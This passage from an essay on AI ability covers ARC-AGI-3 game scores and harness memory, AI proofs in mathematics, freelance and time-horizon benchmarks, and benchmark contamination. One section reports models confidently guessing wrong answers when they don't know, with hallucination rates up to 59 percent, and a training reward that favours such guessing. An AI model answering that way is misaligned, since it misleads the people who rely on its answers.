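for that level. A model that takes 100 moves where people take 10 earns 1 percent, and one that takes twice as many moves as people earns 25 percent. Later levels count for more, and a level that the model doesn't finish earns nothing. To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves, so in official runs the model in the first example would earn 0. Only moves in the game count. A model can think for as long as it likes between them.

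At launch, the foundation set *h* to the number of moves the second-best player took on each level. Since April, it has used the median among players who finished the level, and it has let models earn up to 115 percent on one level to make up for a weaker one. The foundation found that this raised scores by about half a percentage point.

### Mistaking new games for old ones

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, examines why early scores on the private games were so low, at 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. The analysts wrote a correct strategy for each public game, used AI tools to compare it with what the models had written in 160 recorded runs, and checked the findings by hand.

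The models repeatedly mistook the new games for old ones, including Tetris, Breakout, Pong, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated one game as Breakout and wasted moves testing whether it worked the same way, when the game actually required combinations of keys. This is surface matching, because the models relied on how the screen looked rather than how the game behaved.

More often, a model identified what a key did but not how to use it to complete the game. In one game, Opus identified within six moves that one key turned a container and another poured paint. But it never worked out that it should turn the container to the right angle and dip it to copy a picture in the corner. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game finished it.

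A model could also win a level for the wrong reason. Opus played a game called ka59 on the mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The first level was easy enough that it won anyway, in 37 moves. The second level required pushing shapes into place, and Opus kept to its theory and never passed it. People found this game hard too. Of the ten who tried it, three never passed the first level and two passed only the first. But in another game where Opus finished only one level, nine out of ten people finished at least five.

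The two models failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory quickly, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but then moved on to others. In a game based on reflection, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize has no comparable record of what people were thinking, so people may also have started with Tetris, but if so, many of them must have given it up sooner.

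### From under 1 percent to 100

Scores rose quickly within months of that analysis. The results depend on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do during a test. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. Its second harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations.

| 2026 | Model | Games | Own notes only (%) | Reasoning kept (%) |
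|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | semi-private | 0.5 | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | semi-private | 0.43 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | semi-private | 7.8 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | public | 13.3 | 38.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | semi-private | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | semi-private | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | not stated | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | not stated | 49.8 | 97.5 |
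| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | not stated | 81.2 | – |

ARC Prize tests commercial models on the 55 semi-private games, which are harder than the 25 public ones and work differently. The December scores, which Faisal reports, are probably also for the semi-private games. The March score is from the April revision of the foundation's paper, which sets out the median baseline, and the later scores were produced after the change. OpenAI ran the July test itself, on the public games.

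The contest uses a further 55 games, which are fully private. Tufa Labs won it in December with 72.56 percent, and Chen's entry came second, 1.4 points behind. Contestants could build their systems specially for the games, so these scores are better evidence of what preparation can achieve than of how well a general model adapts.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes notes very different from GPT-5.5's guesses about Tetris. Astra invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves should come next. In one plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", the first number in each pair is a coloured mechanism and the second is its new length. These notes amount to a world model, a representation of the game's structure that can predict the result of a move. Opus 5 had already done something similar in July, when it wrote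 equations for a game based on reflection.

Astra, with its reasoning kept and its effort set to maximum, used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and on average 51.7 percent fewer moves per level. ARC Prize acknowledges that its prediction about moves was wrong. It still sees wasteful exploration in systems that try everything, but once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

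The comparison disadvantages Astra because the median leaves out everyone who failed the level. But it also favors Astra because people had little reason to save moves. They earned $5 for each game they finished and had 20 to 30 minutes per game, so they had good reason to hurry, and clicking to see what happens is quicker for a person than planning. Astra could plan without a time limit, which cost about $17,300 at this setting, or $315 for each semi-private game. The human testers cost about $13 for each game they tried. So Astra needed less experience of the game than people did, though not necessarily less thought.

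### The same model with and without its memory

Comparing Astra's two scores is the closest thing here to an experiment on working memory, because the model and the games stayed the same. OpenAI had run a smaller version of this comparison in July, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8 percent on simple games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The record kept Sol's past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once the total passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 screens at most, while the sixth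 level of one public game takes a person about 50 moves.

OpenAI then turned on two settings from its own products. One kept Sol's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it wrote a sixth as much as before. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the same games, so memory alone didn't bring Sol up to that level.

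The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3 percent with Opus 5's 30.2 percent, but Opus 5's score came from the harder games. The article also reports that Chollet accepted settings that OpenAI hadn't developed for this test and that any customer could use, as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

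ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. The well-known scores of 62.7 and 99.9 percent come from different levels, but the gap is almost the same when both are run at maximum effort, where the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 percent. When Astra's earlier reasoning was kept, effort made almost no difference, and it scored 98.0 percent even on "low". When Astra had only its own notes, its score rose from 17.5 percent on "low" to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. More reasoning before each move seems to partly make up for the loss of earlier reasoning.

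With no reasoning effort, Astra scored 35.2 percent using its own notes, twice its score on "low". This may be because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps. If so, the result would fit the idea that losing its reasoning hurt Astra. But neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize reports scores with only one of the two settings on, so it is unknown how much of the difference is due to compaction.

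A lower score can mean that a model failed to finish levels or that it used too many moves. A model that finished every level with 26 percent more moves than people would also score about 63 percent. But ARC Prize counted only 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, out of 480 if it ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six effort levels. Astra solved nearly everything when its reasoning was kept, so it must often have failed to finish games when its reasoning was not kept.

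### Whether memory supplied the ability

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. The Provider Adapter contains no information about the games and no strategy for playing them, and it keeps only thoughts that Astra produced. People also keep their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter puts a model in a situation closer to a person's than the standard harness does. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers have no access to OpenAI's adapter, but by December Gemini 4 Argon was getting a similar boost from its own adapter.

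Better memory also helps a weaker model much less. With the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3 percent on the easier games, while Astra reached 99.9 percent on the harder ones. So Astra could already learn the games, but the standard harness kept much of that ability from showing in its scores.

The standard score still measures a useful ability. A player who can keep only notes has to judge early what will matter later, which tests control over working memory more than its size. In psychological tests, small language models with excellent memory for digits did badly at that kind of control. Fable 5.2's 81.2 percent suggests that the best models have become much better at it. ARC Prize believes that a future general AI should manage with notes alone, although few people could play well if they forgot everything except their notes after every move.

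Some harnesses do add ability. Alexis Fox and colleagues at Duke University gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done, and let it search that record by writing code, so it didn't have to reread everything or decide in advance what to keep. In an early test, the harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. The researchers had built the harness using three public games, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper treats the uneven results as evidence that such methods don't carry over to new games. The results could equally mean that Opus 4.6 had the ideas it needed for one game but not the other, in which case even a perfect memory would not have helped it with the second.

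Fox and colleagues later won first prize for papers in the December contest. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the harness based on searchable history, Astra wrote its own software for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and patrolling guards, and one to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. A route-finding program can search thousands of possible routes, which memory can't do. The human testers had no such tools, not even pencil and paper, so ARC Prize counts these results as the work of the model and its tools together.

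### Training on similar games

AI labs may have prepared their models for games like these. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and The Decoder suggests that the company could have trained it on similar puzzles, rewarding it for exploring and for discovering rules. Anthropic hasn't explained the improvement.

Some evidence comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, and led Opus 4.8 by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle built from common elements, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on similar games, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

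A player who knows the rules before the first move has recognised the game rather than learned it, so the objection looks strong for Opus 5. The model need not have memorised anything in particular, because matching the game's structure to a large family of practice games would have the same effect. ARC Prize tried to prevent this by making the private games unlike the public ones. It also checked that its games differed from each other by testing whether a single program that solved two of them could be less than half as long as two separate programs. But neither precaution stops a laboratory from inventing thousands of games, some of which will happen to resemble the private ones.

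People also bring experience to these games, and many of the testers had presumably played video games for years. According to the foundation's paper, a model's reasoning depends on how well its training covers a subject, while a person's reasoning doesn't. That is hard to reconcile with the research on chess players, who lost about a standard deviation of skill in openings they didn't usually play. The number of moves measures how much a player has to learn once the game begins, and leaves out what people and models learned beforehand.

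The Witness results came out before Astra did, and Astra's own scores count against the idea that it simply recognised the games. Astra lost more than a third of its score when it forgot what it had worked out a few moves earlier. A player who already knew the rules would have lost little, since it could recognise the game again from the screen. Much of what Astra needed must therefore have come from playing, though practice on other games may well have taught it how to explore.

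## What results in mathematics and paid work show

AI's record on unsolved problems in mathematics bears directly on whether models can match the output of skilled people, however the models produce it. A developer can prepare a model for an unfamiliar game by inventing thousands of similar ones, but cannot show it the answer to an unsolved problem, because nobody knows the answer. Solving such problems is also real work, on which skilled people spend whole careers.

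### How often can the same distance occur?

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because each point has four nearest neighbours and each pair is shared by two points.

The grid gives more pairs if the unit is a longer distance. Twelve points lie exactly 5 away from any point: four along its row and column, and eight at an angle, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1, which gives about 6*n* pairs. If the unit is √1105, each point has 32 others at that distance. This is because 1,105 has the prime factors 5, 13 and 17, and each one doubles the number of directions, starting from the four that any grid has. Other primes have the same effect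 if they leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4.

But larger primes make the distance longer, so the grid has to grow. The tenth prime of this kind, 89, still only doubles the number of directions, while the grid needs about 89 times as many points. As a result, Erdős's number of pairs grows only as *n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*), where *c* is a constant, and the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

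In 1984 three mathematicians proved that the number of pairs can't grow faster than *n*^(4/3). Many papers followed, but they brought little improvement until May 20, 2026, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science. That day OpenAI published a disproof of Erdős's conjecture by one of its internal models. For some fixed number *δ* above zero, arbitrarily large sets of *n* points can have at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs. According to OpenAI (2026), Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that *δ* can be 0.014. The gain is small, since *n*^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until *n* is about 3 × 10²¹, but *δ* stays fixed as *n* grows, while Erdős's extra exponent shrinks toward zero.

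### Keeping the primes and changing the numbers

Nine mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and added their own comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from Erdős's grid, where each point can stand for a number *a* + *bi*, with *i* the square root of −1. Among these numbers, 5 is no longer prime, because it equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). The doubling comes from a choice between those two factors.

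Erdős worked in one number system and kept adding larger primes, while the model used a fixed set of primes and moved through a sequence of richer number systems. Each prime splits into more and more factors along the sequence. Sawin later found that a single prime is enough, and the simplified proof uses the prime 101.

The numbers in such a system form a grid in many dimensions, where each point has *f* pairs of coordinates. Keeping only one pair flattens the grid onto a plane. The proof uses steps that have length 1 in every pair of coordinates, so they still have length 1 after the flattening.

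The count then works as follows:

1. The prime splits into *f* pairs of factors, and each pair offers *k* + 1 choices, so there are (*k* + 1)ᶠ combinations.
2. Not every combination corresponds to a usable number. This loss divides the total by at most *r*²ᶠ, where *r* limits how sparse the grid can be.
3. At least ((*k* + 1)/*r*²)ᶠ directions remain. The proof can make *k* as large as it needs, provided that *r* stays fixed while *f* grows.
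4. After some further losses, the number of pairs per point grows as *a*ᶠ for some *a* above 1, while the number of points grows as *b*ᶠ.

Each increase in *f* therefore multiplies the pairs per point by a fixed factor *a* and the number of points by a fixed factor *b*, so the pairs per point are always the same power of *n*, *δ* = log *a*/log *b*. In Erdős's grid, the factor for the number of points kept growing, so the power shrank.

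In most sequences of number systems, *r* would grow and cancel the gain. The proof works because a theorem by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich guarantees that there are sequences in which it doesn't.

### Where the idea came from

Nearly all the parts of the proof were already in the literature. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used primes that split in this way for a different purpose, and three other mathematicians had built sequences with better properties than the proof needs. Researchers had also used such sequences to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. But those problems naturally involve many dimensions, while Erdős's question is about a flat plane. Alon and colleagues describe the use of ever more dimensions as a new idea in the proof.

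Sawin explains why an expert might have missed it. Replacing Erdős's grid with one from any other single number system gives his result again, and nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number systems. He thought of increasing the number of dimensions, but found that approach "very scary" and made no progress.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says a person would have needed to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, think other number systems were worth studying at length, and know the relevant theory well enough to finish. The model met all four conditions. The record of its reasoning shows that it tried many constructions quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the right one.

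The nine disagree about how new this was. Arul Shankar thinks it shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas". Bloom calls the construction a natural but highly non-trivial generalisation of Erdős's. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the same expertise as the nine could have found it in about the time they spent studying the model's proof, but that nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. If she is right, the model's advantage was noticing that number theory was relevant.

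Erdős's question refers only to points and distances, so the model had to connect it to number theory on its own. Patel had found this ability missing. In the business-school experiment, older models almost never made such connections without a hint.

### Hundreds of results and the Riemann hypothesis

Wood also warned that one success doesn't show how often AI claims a proof and is wrong. OpenAI's next large release, in October, at least included a success rate. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had tried about 4,000 problems and solved or made progress on 372, or 9 percent. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the average result took computing equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. If the failures took as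 long as the successes, the model used about 32 hours of such thinking per success, counting the failed attempts.

About 45 percent of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Lean is a programming language whose software checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

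The most famous result came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis after working together for about six weeks. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that certain points where the zeta function equals zero all lie on one line, which would put the tightest possible limit on how irregularly the primes are spread. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day.

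Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge's account of the collaboration. Alpöge chose the direction, combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and Claude then "far outpaced" him. The proof builds on an argument that Sergei Stepanov had used on a simpler relative of the problem. Stepanov's argument relies on repeated roots, which have no obvious equivalent among whole numbers. The new proof uses a chain of transformations to imitate them. Claude suggested the chain's startling length, √*X* for a sum of length *X*.

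### Beyond the training text

In 2000 the mathematician Alain Connes called the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, "totally inaccessible to computers", according to Mint's *AI’s mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory*. When ChatGPT was new, many people held a narrower belief, that language models could retrieve what was in documents but couldn't think originally about mathematics. A mathematician writing in The Indian Express' *When machines do math* admits to having assumed this.

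Models now regularly go beyond their training text, in the sense of establishing something that nobody had written down. One model showed that an arrangement of points can beat Erdős's grid by a fixed power. No document contained such an arrangement, because nearly everyone believed that none existed, and most of what the model had read on the subject would have suggested the opposite of what it found.

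The unit distance proof fits fairly well with sceptics' fallback claim that models only recombine ideas from their training text. A great deal of human mathematics also recombines existing ideas, so the claim doesn't distinguish models from skilled people unless people regularly do something more.

The mathematician Nestor Guillen, in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things* (2026), accepts that models recombine existing ideas, but argues that mathematicians should take communal pride when one produces a novel idea. He treats models as a cultural technology, much as Shalizi and his co-authors do. After he had written most of the essay, two mathematicians announced an AI-assisted result on the equations of fluid flow. One of them gave considerable credit to the ideas of two earlier mathematicians, which Guillen took as support for his view.

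### Search with a good checker, or new ideas?

One explanation for these successes is that models know a great deal of mathematics, try many approaches and can quickly discard the failures. In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, Schneier (2026) sorts the results into counterexamples and new uses of known techniques. For example, Alpöge and Claude had earlier found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. It was hard to find among the many possibilities but quick to check.

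Until the autumn, the record fitted this explanation. In August, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers noted in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved were solved by finding counterexamples. He added that models could also prove difficult statements, and that it is surprisingly hard to define a counterexample. He reasoned that if models were better than people at everything in mathematics, their speed would have produced a flood of results. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came out eight weeks after he wrote this, and the Riemann proof, which is not a counterexample, came in November.

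Others see new ideas in the results. The Decoder's *Fields Medalist says ChatGPT 5.5 Pro delivered "PhD-level" math research* describes a session in which Gowers gave ChatGPT open questions about sums of whole numbers. On one, the model replaced part of an existing proof with a device well known in a neighbouring field, as Schneier's account would predict. It then turned to a harder version, on which Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student, had published a result. Rajagopal considered its first improvement a routine modification of his own work. For the next improvement, the model found a counterintuitive way to fit certain structures into a much smaller range of numbers. Rajagopal called that idea "completely original" as far as he could tell, and said he would have been proud to find it after a week or two. The surrounding proof still used methods similar to his.

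Gowers has suggested a way to make the disagreement more precise. In his comments in the write-up by Alon and colleagues, he measures a proof's difficulty by the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hint is *k* bits long and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

2ᵏ + *t*

The first term is there because someone without the hint could try all 2ᵏ possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" is a hint of about one bit, although it was worth more here because few people expected one to exist. Gowers guesses the whole hint for the unit distance problem would be fairly short. He thinks the hint for a related theorem, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved with several surprising tools, would be much longer.

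Blind search can find only short hints in a few hours. At one try a second, it can test every 13-bit hint in three hours. At a thousand tries a second, it can test every 23-bit hint in the same time, but a 40-bit hint would take about 35 years. So if the October proofs needed long hints, the model must have guided the search well. The network would then have the same role as recognition in Gobet's account of chess, suggesting moves for the search to examine.

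This doesn't settle the matter, because no one has measured the hints for those proofs, but it does make "only search" a weak description. Gowers expected any remaining human advantage to be that people explore possible hints more efficiently than models, and he saw no obvious sign of this in the model's reasoning.

The Riemann proof doesn't yet show which explanation is right either. In March, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). New mathematics would be strong evidence for new ideas, but a new connection would fit both explanations. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's earlier proof of a weaker statement. His first impression of the full proof was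 that it looked completely different (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*).

### Understanding a proof and choosing a question

Finding proofs is only part of a mathematician's work. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a letter signed by Tao and 24 other Fields medallists. They accept that models can solve major problems in many fields, but they call solving problems a "tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and object that AI companies are pursuing the proxy. People who solved famous problems usually had to develop new insights, which others then simplified and taught. A company that rushes to announce solutions can skip these steps.

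Mathematicians understand one of the two best-known results much better than the other. They reduced the unit distance proof to a few pages within weeks, and when Bloom asked whether it had taught them something about geometry, his own answer was "a moderated yes". Alpöge doesn't yet understand everything in the Riemann proof. A computer can confirm that all 17 million lines of it are valid, but that doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true.

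In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees with much of the letter. He argues that some mathematicians want understanding in order to solve problems, while others solve problems in order to understand, and that neither attitude is wrong. He also had a personal reason to be disappointed, because his group at Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and language models now prove theorems without that help. This is good evidence that a machine can match skilled output without anyone first working out how skilled people think.

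Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has changed before. He cites the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is thousands of pages long, more than any one person can absorb. This is a fair precedent for a proof that nobody fully grasps, but people wrote every part of the classification proof, so somebody had understood each part.

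Some mathematicians think models also fail to ask the right questions. A professor writing in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* gives the example of compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets an MRI machine build an image from far fewer measurements. The researchers who developed it had to suspect that so few measurements could be enough, and the professor believes current models wouldn't have known to ask. Speakers at a Stanford symposium in May had already listed choosing concepts and questions among the things that remain human, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026).

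The record is consistent with this but doesn't test it. OpenAI gave its models lists of problems that people had already posed, and Alpöge chose the direction for the Riemann proof. We can't tell whether a model can find good questions if nobody asks it for any. Models do choose what to pursue within a problem, and the decision to look for a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture was better than the choice most experts had made. Gowers expects AI to become good at asking questions soon. But it may take decades to learn whether a question was good, which makes this skill hard to reward in training.

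### A discovery that is slow to check

Biology has nothing like Lean. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system similar to CRISPR, a bacterial defence that biologists adapted to edit genes. A computer can quickly confirm that a sequence is in a database, but finding out what the enzymes do takes laboratory work, and their function was still unknown in early October.

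The source of the idea is also in dispute. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

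Two groups searching the same databases could easily find the same system. But if the agents got the idea from Copenhagen, even indirectly, their search would show much less about discovery. Mathematics has had similar disputes. In September OpenAI used thousands of agents to solve another Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, in 88 hours. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused the company of copying an approach that he and Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denied that it had access to their work. Proof checkers can't help with such disputes, because they check whether an argument is valid, not where it came from.

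### Freelance projects

Most skilled work can't be checked with a proof, so it has to be judged in other ways. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had done for pay, and people judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21 percent.

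This is a demanding measure of output, because the model has to match a professional on a complete job. The best model still fails on most projects, and a client doesn't know in advance which ones. Suppose a client tries the model first and hires a person whenever it fails. If the person charges *H*, the model succeeds with probability *p*, and running it and checking its work cost *R* and *C*, the client saves money only if

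*R* + *C* < *pH*

At a 2.5 percent success rate, a client saves money only if running the model and checking its work cost less than a fortieth of the freelancer's fee per attempt. At 41.3 percent, they can cost up to about two-fifths of the fee, so a better model can make slow checking affordable. This assumes that the client notices every failure and that failed work is useless.

### Longer tasks

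METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model spends working. A model with an eight-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that would take a skilled person eight hours, so it can't be trusted with every job of that length.

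The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts it at up to 27 hours for public models, and estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The 27-hour figure comes from new and harder tasks, so it isn't strictly comparable with the March 2025 figure.

An agent that made one uncorrected mistake an hour would almost never finish a 27-hour job, so these models must either make few serious mistakes or catch many of them. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people that METR tested. But the tasks are mostly about software, and those used to calculate the 27-hour figure have checkable answers. METR also finds improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but doesn't give a comparable time horizon for them.

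### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A skilled person also needs to know when to say "I don't know". The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this in AI models with factual questions. Its hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly instead of declining, out of all the questions it did not answer correctly.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...*, published a month earlier, gives 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The models weren't all run at the same level of effort.

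These figures measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose a model knows 900 of 1,000 answers and answers 59 percent of the rest wrongly. It gives 59 wrong answers. A model that knows only 400 and answers 11 percent of the rest wrongly gives 66. A large memory can therefore hide a habit of guessing, except on obscure subjects, where the model knows fewer of the answers.

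Training may encourage the habit. Under the plain reward of 1 for a matching answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing always pays. If a wrong answer instead cost *w* points, guessing would pay only when

*p* > *w*/(1 + *w*)

If a wrong answer loses one point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure. The figures from Artificial Analysis don't show how each company trained its models, but the gap between 4 and 59 percent suggests that learning from text doesn't inevitably lead to heavy guessing.

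### Does performance follow the cost of checking?

*Math 2.0* (Tao, 2026), the slides for a lecture at Caltech in October, lists three features that make proofs suit machine learning: anyone can verify a proof objectively, it exists entirely in digital form, and there is a large, high-quality literature to learn from. AI companies therefore put mathematics ahead of other uses. Tao contrasts AI's results in mathematics with its poor performance on tasks that are subjective, depend on the physical world or have little data. Even in mathematics, he says, most problems at the frontier remain unsolved after massive spending on computing.

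When answers are easy to check, developers can reward right ones millions of times during training, and users can later discard wrong ones. Discarding them cuts the false alarms in the formula for the share of good links almost to zero. OpenAI's model failed on about nine problems in ten. Failing that often would drive away a lawyer's clients, but it did little harm here because researchers could identify the successes.

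The guessing rates show that easy checking isn't enough by itself, and that what the developer rewards also matters. Factual questions with known answers are among the easiest things for a program to mark, yet two of the leading models still guessed at least half the time when they didn't know the answer.

The Remote Labor Index suggests that easy checking isn't strictly necessary either. People have to judge its projects, and scores still rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. Some of that rise may have come from skills that developers can check automatically, such as writing code, and some from models learning to imitate human judges. The effect of checking is also hard to separate from that of Tao's other two features, because freelance computer work shares both with mathematics. It is already digital, and the internet is full of similar work. Nursing and most laboratory work don't share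 these advantages.

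## What a decisive test would look like

All three views can explain AI's successes after the fact. For the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, someone who thinks pattern matching is enough can say the model recognised a structure from number theory. A critic can say it only recombined known ideas, and someone who credits memory can say it had read more of the literature than any geometer. A test separates the views only if they predict different results and their supporters commit to those predictions beforehand.

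Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that a language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions but is structurally incapable of coming up with those assumptions. The Erdős disproof appeared four months later. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang Jiaxin, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*, the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan called the disproof real conceptual progress that introduced small new abstractions, though it still combined ideas from the literature. Whether the disproof counts against Zahavy's claim depends on how large a new abstraction has to be to count as a jump.

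### What a benchmark score can hide

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, and developers who know its format can train for it. If a model has effectively seen a share *c* of the questions and answers those correctly, and its accuracy on the rest is *a*, it scores

*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

A model that scores 58 percent on a test could be able to answer 58 percent of new questions correctly, or it could be able to answer only 40 percent of them and have already seen 30 percent of the test.

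*ARC Prize 2025* concludes that keeping test questions secret, once the main protection against inflated scores, is no longer enough when the private questions closely resemble the public ones, because training a reasoning model on the public set can improve its results on both. The ARC Prize Foundation couldn't tell how much this had raised scores on its own puzzles.

Even a clean score may measure the wrong thing. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea of construct validity, the extent to which test scores behave as a theory of the ability predicts. AI researchers often skip this check. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring What Matters* (2025) and found that only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites evidence that familiarity with a test's format explains much of the difference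 between models' scores.

Mullainathan and his colleagues trained a model on many imaginary solar systems that obeyed Newton's laws, and it learned something about the orbits. But when they looked for the law of gravity it was using, they found a different wrong law for each system. A test of predicted orbits alone could have missed this.

### What each view has to predict

These predictions are one way to make the three views testable. Individual authors would word theirs differently.

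| Test | Pattern matching is enough | Something more is needed | Memory can make up for weak connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text ends at a chosen date | Better models make more of the later discoveries, eventually including new theories | Models combine known findings but never reach new theories | Models mostly find short links between distant subjects |
| Training text omits one concept | Better models reinvent it from related patterns | Models work around the gap without forming the concept | Success depends on how much related text remains |
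| Memory and model vary separately | Better models do better with the same memory | Neither change is enough for unfamiliar problems | A weak model with a large memory matches a strong one with a small memory |
| Models must produce new ideas | The share of good ideas approaches that of experts | Fundamentally new ideas fail when tested | Models produce many ideas, of which a few are good |

### Training a model on the past

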